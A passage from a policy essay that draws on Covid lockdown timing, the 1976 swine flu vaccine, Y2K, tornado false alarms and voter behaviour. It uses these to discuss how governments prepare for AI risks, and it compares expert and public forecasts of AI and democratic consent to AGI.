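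The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, objected in February 2026 to the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" its figure. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had also told the regulator that the simulation moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of acting a week sooner, and does not isolate the effect of locking down on 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the conclusion about timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

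Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, make a more basic criticism. Because a lockdown is a last resort, governments impose it only while cases or deaths are rising, and both must eventually fall. Cases and deaths would therefore rise before a lockdown and fall after it even if infections had already begun to drop for another reason. In their model, half of the people who died did so more than 23 days after infection, so the number of deaths on a given day is a poor guide to how many people are catching the virus that day. Working backwards from the dates of deaths, Wood and colleagues found that new infections in England were probably falling before 23 March. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun gave a similar result.

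If they are right, the lockdown did less than Knock and colleagues thought, but this is hardly a reason to wait. If infections fell before the order, it was probably because people were already keeping apart, which suggests that milder measures could have worked if they had come sooner. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who gave evidence to the Inquiry, argues in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that governments should prioritize avoiding lockdowns in future pandemics. He complains that witnesses said surprisingly little about how Britain could have managed without a lockdown.

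Wood and colleagues also think that officials overestimated how far the virus would spread if left alone. People who meet many others tend to catch a virus early, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly. The models used to advise the government included differences between age groups but little other variation between people. The paper gives a formula for the share of the population that eventually catches the virus. If each infected person at first infects three others, that share is about 88% with the variation those models assumed, but about 51% with the variation in one estimate for England and Scotland. Officials may therefore have underestimated how many people had the virus in March while overestimating how many would eventually get it.

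The response was also very expensive. Wood and colleagues assume it saved at most 300,000 lives, adding ten years to each, and cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost economic activity. That comes to about £330,000 per year of life, more than ten times what Britain's health service will normally pay for a new drug. They attribute the whole economic loss to the government's measures, although many people would have stayed at home anyway, as they partly concede. They also compare the measures with doing very little. If acting a week earlier would have halved the length of the lockdown, early action would have saved money as well as lives.

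### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In February 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The virus spread to more than 200 of them, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The US government decided to offer a vaccine to the whole population. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but no pandemic followed.

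*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives an insider's account of the decision. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control, the agency responsible, and lost his job over the programme. Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished making the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. Restarting production after that would have taken months. According to the memo recommending the programme, the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

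Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes muscle weakness or paralysis, usually temporary. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December and began a national search for cases. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 patients between October and January. Nearly half of them, 532, had recently had the vaccine, compared with only about a fifth of all Americans, though some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* gives a figure of 450 cases, or one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. More than 30 people died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*.

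The decision may still have been reasonable. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one unvaccinated person in 2,000, and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. Vaccinating 45 million people would then have saved 11,250 lives in a pandemic. If the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.3%, the programme could be expected to save more lives than the 30 lost to the vaccine.

But the government had a better alternative than doing nothing. It could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, as one member of the advisory committee wanted. Production took months and could not wait, but vaccinations could not be undone, so a stockpile would have kept most of the value of being able to decide later. Sencer and Millar reply that the disease would have spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. That was a serious risk in March, but the argument weakened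 with each month in which nobody found another outbreak. They admit that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

A government that expects dangerous AI could likewise write emergency powers early and wait for evidence of danger before using them.

The programme also damaged public trust, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Discover describes an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". When a new swine flu arrived in 2009, the infectious disease specialist William Schaffner spoke of a "lingering concern from 1976", according to *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*. These impressions from journalists and doctors do not show how many people refused a later vaccine because of what happened in 1976.

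People had other reasons for distrust besides the side effects. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, which made people think something was wrong with it. Newspapers reported that the programme cost $1.9 billion, when it actually cost $137 million. President Ford announced the programme himself and had his own injection photographed in an election year, so it looked political. A government could avoid some of these mistakes even if its forecast was wrong.

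### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored only the last two digits of the year. To find the age of someone born in 1960, such a program would subtract 60 from 99 in 1999 and get 39, but in 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting such errors. PMI's *Reflection on Y2K* gives an official figure of $8.34 billion for US government spending and an estimate of $300 billion for spending worldwide.

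Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and some people concluded that the Y2K danger had been invented. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* reports that technology managers were praised but also accused of exaggerating the threat. But a quiet New Year was almost certain whether programmers had fixed a serious problem or there had never been one, so it wasn't evidence for either view. When preparation succeeds, it is often hard to show that it was needed, because the disaster doesn't happen.

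Better evidence existed, but mostly inside companies. Frank Petersmark, a vice president at the insurer Amerisure, told Computerworld that the code his staff had examined would have failed if left alone. A company could also set the clock forward on a copy of an uncorrected system and see what broke. If AI developers published the attacks their safeguards had blocked, along with tests of the same models without those safeguards, outsiders would have more evidence than the absence of a catastrophe.

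The argument that much of the money was wasted relies partly on evidence from countries that spent little. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* points out that Russia, China and small African nations had few problems. But these countries may have had fewer vulnerable systems, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. The economist Quiggin (2005) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

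The claim that preparation was misdirected is easier to defend, because the right amount depended on the system. Suppose a company can correct any program in advance for $10,000, or wait and spend $30,000 if it fails. Correcting it in advance is cheaper on average only if the chance of failure is above one in three. But if the program runs a hospital's equipment and a failure would cost $5 million, correcting it is worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%. A company that corrected every program to the same standard could have prevented a disaster and still wasted most of its budget.

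Robin Guenier, who had led a British campaign to prepare businesses for Y2K, defended the spending two months after the date change. In *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000), he compares the spending to fire insurance and says companies that did nothing were lucky. He blames the media for inventing "expert predictions" that planes would fall from the sky, when the real risk was that ordinary business systems would mishandle dates. Many systems did, and he expected more to do so during the year.

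The quiet outcome also matched what governments had said by then. *The Y2K scare* notes that before the end of 1999, officials were reassuring people that the repairs had largely solved the problem and disruption would be minor. People instead remembered the apocalyptic forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

### False alarms and missed dates

People who have heard too many false alarms may ignore a real one, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because there are thousands of them and each is either followed by a tornado or not. If only 25 of 100 warnings are followed by a tornado, the false-alarm ratio is 75%.

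Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people, although earlier research had found little sign of an effect. If forecasters issued fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, they would miss more tornadoes or give people less time to shelter.

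Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties. Later survey research makes the explanation less certain, because residents of counties with more false alarms did not think they had experienced more. The actual rate still predicted how people responded to a warning, but it is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they had not noticed. People also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, since a tornado that misses one town may hit the next.

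Forecasts about AI are even less clear-cut. When a tornado warning expires, the danger has passed, but if AI does not replace a profession by 2026 as forecast, it may still do so in 2030. Hinton got the date wrong in his claim about radiologists, but he still thinks he was right about the direction. People in a tornado zone also hear repeated warnings from one weather service, while AI forecasts come from many people who disagree. A listener who doesn't distinguish between these forecasters may blame all of them for the boldest one's mistake.

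When a forecast event doesn't happen, a forecaster who was more confident that it would should lose more trust. Suppose a listener thinks two experts are equally likely to be right. One says there is a 30% chance that AI will cause mass layoffs by the end of 2027, and the other says 5%. If no layoffs come, the listener's confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50% to 42%, because 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) is about 0.42. If the first expert had said 95% instead of 30%, the listener's confidence in that expert should fall to 5%.

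Headlines tend to report the year in a forecast without its probability, so a careful forecaster can lose as much public trust as a reckless one if the event doesn't happen by then. Campaigners who name a near date may get attention now but make people less likely to believe later warnings. They could instead describe what AI would have to be able to do before a danger became serious, as Karnofsky's if-then commitments do, so that the warning doesn't depend on a date.

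Nobody has tested whether failed forecasts about AI make people ignore later ones. The tornado results suggest that the risk is real but are too mixed to show how large it is. A government that avoided every false alarm would have to wait until a danger was certain before preparing for it.

### What voters reward

Even a government with a good forecast may have little electoral reason to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how Americans voted after their government spent money on disaster relief and preparedness. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal records of spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and earthquake planning.

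Their method compares each county with its own record in other elections, after allowing for national swings, so a county that always votes for the same party does not distort the result. They also accounted for the damage each county suffered and how it had voted last time, because counties that supported the president's party tended to receive more relief.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. By this estimate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, and the difference between the effects of relief and preparedness spending was far too large to be due to chance. The method cannot fully rule out that presidents sent relief to places where their party was gaining support for other reasons.

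Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending in a county with the damage it suffered later. They estimated that 1% more spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending came to $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle. Because flood defences last beyond one cycle, Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 for each dollar spent, after allowing for interest and wear.

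This is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and an additional project would probably do less good. But the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, so it probably still had worthwhile projects to fund.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when a president had started and finished them within one term, so the problem was probably not that a successor got the credit. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to local governments, for example to clear debris. Cheques are easier to notice than preparedness because people cannot see how much flood damage a better embankment prevented.

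This casts doubt on the idea that a better-informed public would be better prepared. A voter could predict exactly how fast AI will improve and still be unable to tell which layoffs or accidents a policy had prevented. If voters treat AI as they treated floods, a president would gain support by sending money to laid-off office workers, but not by having built the system that could pay them quickly. Knowing about a danger does not seem to be enough either, since Americans in areas prone to wildfires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to pay for preparedness.

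Newer research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that the public wants both preparedness and relief, and that legislators neglect preparedness partly because they assume voters prefer relief. This finding and Healy and Malhotra's could both be right, since people may value preparedness when they think about it and still not know, on election day, whether the president paid for any. If so, governments could gain support by making preparation more visible, for example by publishing the results of emergency exercises or naming the projects that limited the damage from a storm.

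### Do people panic?

Frazier worries that frightening forecasts push governments into hasty laws, and officials sometimes withhold bad news because they expect the public to panic. Sociologists have studied behavior in disasters since the 1950s and have found that panic, meaning people losing self-control and abandoning one another, is rare. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* describes high morale and solidarity among people in disasters.

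Schneier's *Elite Panic* quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit on the leading disaster researchers, including Enrico Quarantelli, Kathleen Tierney and Lee Clarke. She says their work gave them great confidence in ordinary people and made them deeply critical of institutions. In her account, officials tend to expect the public to behave selfishly. *Elite Panic* also reproduces Tierney's list of what drives officials' own panic, which includes fear of social disorder, an obsession with looting, and action based on rumour.

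Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish leaders who fear panic, leaders who cause it, and leaders who panic themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, but call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Nobody has a complete list of disasters from which to calculate how often officials or the public panic.

In this section's cases, leaders erred both by playing down dangers and by exaggerating them. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. British advisers, by contrast, recommended on 22 March 2020 that "the perceived level of personal threat" should rise among the complacent, through "hard hitting emotional messaging". Wood and colleagues, who quote the recommendation, think such messages exaggerated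 the risk to healthy young people. In 1976 the Center for Disease Control deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, but an official in the health department raised it in a memo to the White House. The alarm that led to mass vaccination began among officials, before most of the public had heard of the virus.

Fear of panic is therefore a weak reason for a government or company to hide an AI incident. Secrecy also makes people more likely to underestimate the danger, and they may trust later warnings less if they find out about the incident. But the disaster research is mostly about how people treat one another during emergencies such as fires, floods and attacks. It does not show that frightened voters choose good laws, or that investors stay calm. A bank's customers can each act sensibly by withdrawing their savings and still cause the bank to fail.

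## When insiders and the public expect different futures

When a company hides an AI incident, it accepts a risk on behalf of people who don't know about it. The same could happen with AI development as a whole. AI insiders, the people who build the most advanced systems or see them before release, may expect a future that most voters have never imagined. Voters might then accept a course they would have rejected if they had known where it led.

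### Consent and knowledge

Even if companies and governments make wise choices about AI, people cannot consent to those choices, or contest them, without knowing the likely results. Similarly, a patient who signs a form for a routine operation has not consented to having her leg amputated, even if the amputation saves her life.

The political theorist Robert Dahl (1989) set out criteria for a democratic process in *Democracy and Its Critics*. One criterion, "enlightened understanding", requires that citizens have adequate and equal opportunities to work out what they want on an issue before a decision is due. Another is that citizens have the final say over which issues they decide.

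Enlightened understanding requires that voters have the opportunity to learn about AI, not that they forecast it correctly. If companies published everything they knew and voters ignored it, the country would come closer to meeting this criterion than if companies kept their results secret and voters happened to guess right. The criterion also cannot require certainty about the future, since nobody in 1900 knew what cars would do to cities.

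A second principle is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces it to a phrase in Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Taken literally, the principle would give a call-centre worker in Manila a say in what a company in San Francisco builds. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments of this kind leave unclear what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery can put an older one out of business, but few people think the older bakery's owner should get a vote on whether the new one opens.

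The case for a public say over AI therefore needs more than the claim that AI will affect people. The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests adding that people can't opt out. Someone who dislikes smartphones can go without one, but a worker can't choose whether her employer replaces her with AI. The bakery's owner couldn't opt out of competition either, though, so much of the argument has to rest on how large and permanent AI's effects would be.

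### How experts and the public differ

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over 20 years | 35% | 15% |
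| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Government will regulate AI too little rather than too much | 58% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

How the public's expectations of AI compared with the experts' depended on the topic. The public expected more damage to jobs in general than the experts did, but less to truck drivers' jobs. The two groups nearly agreed on regulation and trust in companies.

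Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, on subjects that included business and ethics as well as engineering, and most were not insiders. Pew did not weight their answers to match any larger population. Among these experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive impact, so a sample with equal numbers of each would have averaged about 50% instead of 56%. The figures are also getting old, though Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index still relies on them.

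In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When the researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, 7% named jobs and 3% named an existential risk.

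Experts can misjudge the public too. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of adults said they did. Some of that difference may be the public's error, because people often use AI without realising it, as when software filters their email. Yam also reported that 36% of adults thought people were making AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is and 21% a bigger deal, which makes it unlikely that most of the public thinks AI is hype.

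### What will happen and whether it is good

Some people may oppose AI because they expect it to fail, and others because they dislike what it will do when it works. Better information might change only the first group's minds. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about forecasts and values separately in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a survey of 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI would do within ten years.

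People rated how likely each statement was, how risky and how useful the development would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts considered the developments more likely (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5) than the public did. Both groups' average ratings of overall value were negative, at −4 among experts and −20 among the public.

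| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +25 | +30 | +25 | −15 |
| drives cars independently | +60 | +69 | +50 | +4 |
| controls our search for partners | +54 | +24 | −17 | −16 |
| knows my secrets | +53 | +18 | −50 | −46 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |

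Experts and the public gave similar forecasts for AI that surpasses human abilities, but only the experts welcomed it. Showing the public more evidence of AI's capabilities would not settle that disagreement. Both groups had a similar dislike of AI that knows people's secrets, but the public thought it much less likely. People may therefore be failing to resist a development they would oppose if they expected it.

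The public also thought a loss of human control much more likely than the experts did, which means that whether ordinary people seem to underestimate AI depends on the outcome. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their averages have a margin of error of roughly 25 points. Because these gaps are also among the widest on the list, some would probably shrink in a repeat survey.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how each group weighs risks against benefits. With ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, their results are approximately

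experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

The public gives risk almost twice as much weight as the experts do. This explains almost none of the difference in average value, although the paper treats it as an important source of misalignment between the two groups. Putting the experts' average risk (0.19) and benefit (0.15) into the public's formula gives a value of about 0, slightly higher than the experts' own −0.04. A public that saw the same risks and benefits as the experts would therefore value AI at least as highly as they do.

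Ratings of usefulness include value judgements, so the disagreement may be less factual than it looks. For example, the public rated the usefulness of AI that creates valuable art which people trade for money at −38, while the experts rated it at +4. Someone who gives a low rating because they think machine-made art is pointless has not made a forecasting error.

### Forecasts from 2026

Newer surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether the public expects slower progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Members of the public gave this scenario an average probability of 18%, while economists gave it 14% and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate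 predictions) gave it 13%.

People who don't know what to expect may spread their confidence evenly over the options, which would raise the figure for the least likely one. The public's answers were 41%, 41% and 18%, somewhat more even than the economists' 39%, 47% and 14%. Respondents also had no way to say that they expected less progress than in the slow scenario, which already included AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

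Differences between the groups were small compared with the differences within them. Experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast it would arrive. Bregman and Frazier also disagree more about AI's effects than about how fast it will arrive.

Economists and the public made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, while the public supported all three. Economists may know more about the costs of a job guarantee, or the public may care more about security. In either case, the public would probably still vote differently from economists even if it learned to forecast as they do.

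The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found a larger gap between insiders and the public. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In 2025 the institute had also asked how important AI would be as a technology by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

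In the same survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, far more than the 17% Pew found. The institute draws its public panel largely from people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so its members may follow AI more closely than most voters. The gap in timelines between insiders and ordinary voters could therefore be even wider.

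### Should democracies allow AGI at all?

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who advised President Biden on domestic policy, ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI. They define AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Most people who debate AI policy assume that companies will keep building more capable systems, and discuss what rules those companies should follow.

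Lazar and Pascal first argue that companies should not pursue AGI, at least without public approval. They say it could disrupt economies and politics more than any earlier invention, but a few people at a few companies have chosen to pursue it, and a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life it would change. Guardrails reduce the harm along the way but still let the companies decide whether to pursue AGI. Lazar and Pascal deny that AGI is inevitable, and cite human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology.

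They said AI was still far from AGI, but gave several reasons not to wait. Developers expected to reach AGI in two to five years, and even some prominent sceptics did not rule it out within the decade. Investment also narrows the options. Once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, their interests will determine what it does, and the public can offer "inputs" only where the company invites them.

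The last part of the argument supposes that AGI works as intended. If it governs better than people do, institutions will be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and eventually decide what society should aim for. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human oversight would prevent this, because people tend to supervise automated systems badly. By the time everyone agreed that AGI was possible, voters might have lost the power to refuse it, in which case delay would forfeit the entire benefit, to use the terms of the payment system example.

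The cloning comparison is the weakest step. Few businesses stood to profit from cloning people, and lawmakers can define exactly what a cloned person is. AGI would develop from the same models that people already use to write emails and software, so lawmakers would have to choose a point in a gradual improvement at which a ban applies. A ban in one democracy would also leave companies elsewhere free to continue, which is why Bregman rejects a moratorium.

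Lazar and Pascal call private pursuit of AGI "self-evidently undemocratic", but democracies normally let people invent things without a vote, so Lazar and Pascal need to show that AGI is an exception. The possible loss of self-government is a good reason to treat it as one, and a stronger one than the number of people AGI would affect.

How urgent the question is depends on when AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher bar for AGI, which must outperform, at a limited cost, a professional at about the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. That leaves more time than Lazar and Pascal feared, but 20% is high for something that voters could not undo.

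Lazar has since put more emphasis on uncertainty, writing in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* that AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world, but also that AI may be the best hope for institutions that are already failing. If the range of possible outcomes is that wide, insiders have no single expected future to disclose. The public would have to decide whether to accept a gamble, and would need to know how much experts disagree.

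### Reasons not to defer to insiders

One objection is that insiders profit from high expectations of AI, which attract investors and customers. Even a frightening forecast makes the product look powerful to investors. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards assessors with financial or political stakes. They also cite a prediction from sociology that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. The most confident forecasts may therefore come from people who fund or sell AI rather than those who build it.

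Insiders and experts have also been wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, most of whom expected far less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. The public therefore has no single insider forecast to adopt.

Experts have also underestimated AI. The median expert on that panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In spring 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Since experts have erred in both directions, their record is a reason to doubt their dates but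 not to assume that change will be slower than they say.

The public's doubts may also be reasonable. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which 49% of Americans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Researchers often attribute such views to ignorance. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, calls this a "deficit model" of the public. Her survey suggests that people can have well-developed views about AI's effects without knowing the technical details. Distrust of companies isn't a sign of ignorance either, since 60% of the university experts in Pew's survey shared it, compared with 39% of the experts in private companies.

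In Modhvadia's survey, 61% of people in Britain had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI might help determine who is eligible for welfare benefits. This ignorance matters because people can't contest a decision on the ground that a machine made it badly if they don't know a machine was involved.

Deferring to insiders would be undemocratic in itself. Dahl called rule by experts "guardianship" and criticised it at length. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out the case for letting experts lead: voting cannot settle scientific questions, public debate exaggerates both AI's dangers and its benefits, and AI changes faster than democracies deliberate. It replies that many decisions about AI concern its effects on society, which people can judge after learning a few core concepts. An engineer may know better than a teacher whether AI will be able to teach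 a class, but has no special authority on whether AI should be used to teach one.

The legitimacy argument still holds despite these objections if it requires only that voters know what insiders know, including how uncertain insiders are, without having to agree with them. In practice, though, whoever writes the explanation can influence what voters conclude, so it matters a great deal who provides the information.

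### Ways to narrow the gap

AI companies could publish the data behind their own expectations. OpenAI published some of its data in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, including its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A model has a loss of 1.39 if it always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance, and 0.69 if it always gives it a one-in-two chance. METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years.

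Outsiders could not have made that calculation without the data, so the release narrowed the gap between OpenAI and independent researchers. It probably did little for voters, who cannot tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model could do a paralegal's job. When releases are voluntary, a company also chooses what to share and can stop when the results become embarrassing. If Karger and colleagues are right about the main source of expert disagreement, better capability data would not resolve most of it. Voters also need evidence about AI's effects, such as layoff notices that list the tasks a system has taken over.

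Incident reports are much easier to understand. Disclosing them could quickly change what people expect, as the Engagious focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests. But a list of failures gives little indication of how common they are. Twenty incidents in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while 20 in a billion might not be, so companies should report how many times their agents ran as well as what went wrong. Without that figure, people could form a new misjudgement about how often agents fail.

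A public evaluator with legal access to AI models before release could describe in plain language what the models can do. It would have to overcome distrust of both companies and government. In a July 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves. In 2023, 63% of Americans also thought government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of emerging technologies. An evaluator would need technical staff and independence from both ministers and companies, and it would need to regularly publish forecasts that people can check later. The Forecasting Research Institute set a useful example in 2025 by assessing the near-term accuracy of an earlier forecasting tournament on existential risk.

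Unlike these measures, citizens' assemblies get people to focus on an issue, by choosing them at random and giving them time, payment and access to experts. Ter-Minassian examines the French climate convention of 2019, which brought together 150 citizens to propose ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They met for seven sessions over several months and produced 149 proposals, which suggests that ordinary people can deal with a technical subject.

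The convention also had trouble with outside influence. Some members felt that the experts were steering them, activists lobbied members near the venue, and members had too little time to consider the more than 1,000 contributions from the public. Expert influence would be harder to manage in an assembly on AI, because many of the people who understand the latest models work for the companies that sell them. The assembly could reduce this influence by hearing from experts who disagree and letting its members choose some of the witnesses.

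An assembly informs only its members, but the views of 150 people chosen at random could still provide an estimate, within about eight percentage points, of what the country would think after studying the question. If members voted at the start and the end, the change would help show how much of the public's view depends on missing information and how much on values. Neither Pew's survey nor the German one can do that. Assemblies could also include people outside the country that builds the technology, and a paper from Harvard's Ash Center argues that representative deliberation could work across borders.

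The French president promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without a filter", but the government did not adopt most of them in their original form, and its 2021 law weakened several. The law came about two years after the convention began. At AI's recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about six times in that period, so an assembly would do better to decide what it wants from AI than to judge particular models. A permanent body could respond faster. According to *California Writes Public Deliberation Into Law*, a new law is meant to make the state's deliberation programme, Engaged California, last.

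In Lazar and Pascal's terms, an assembly that can only advise gives the public input but not control. If a legislature had to hold a recorded vote on each of the assembly's proposals and explain any rejection, voters would at least know who had overruled them. They could then ask an assembly whether companies should pursue AGI at all, which publishing more data cannot answer.
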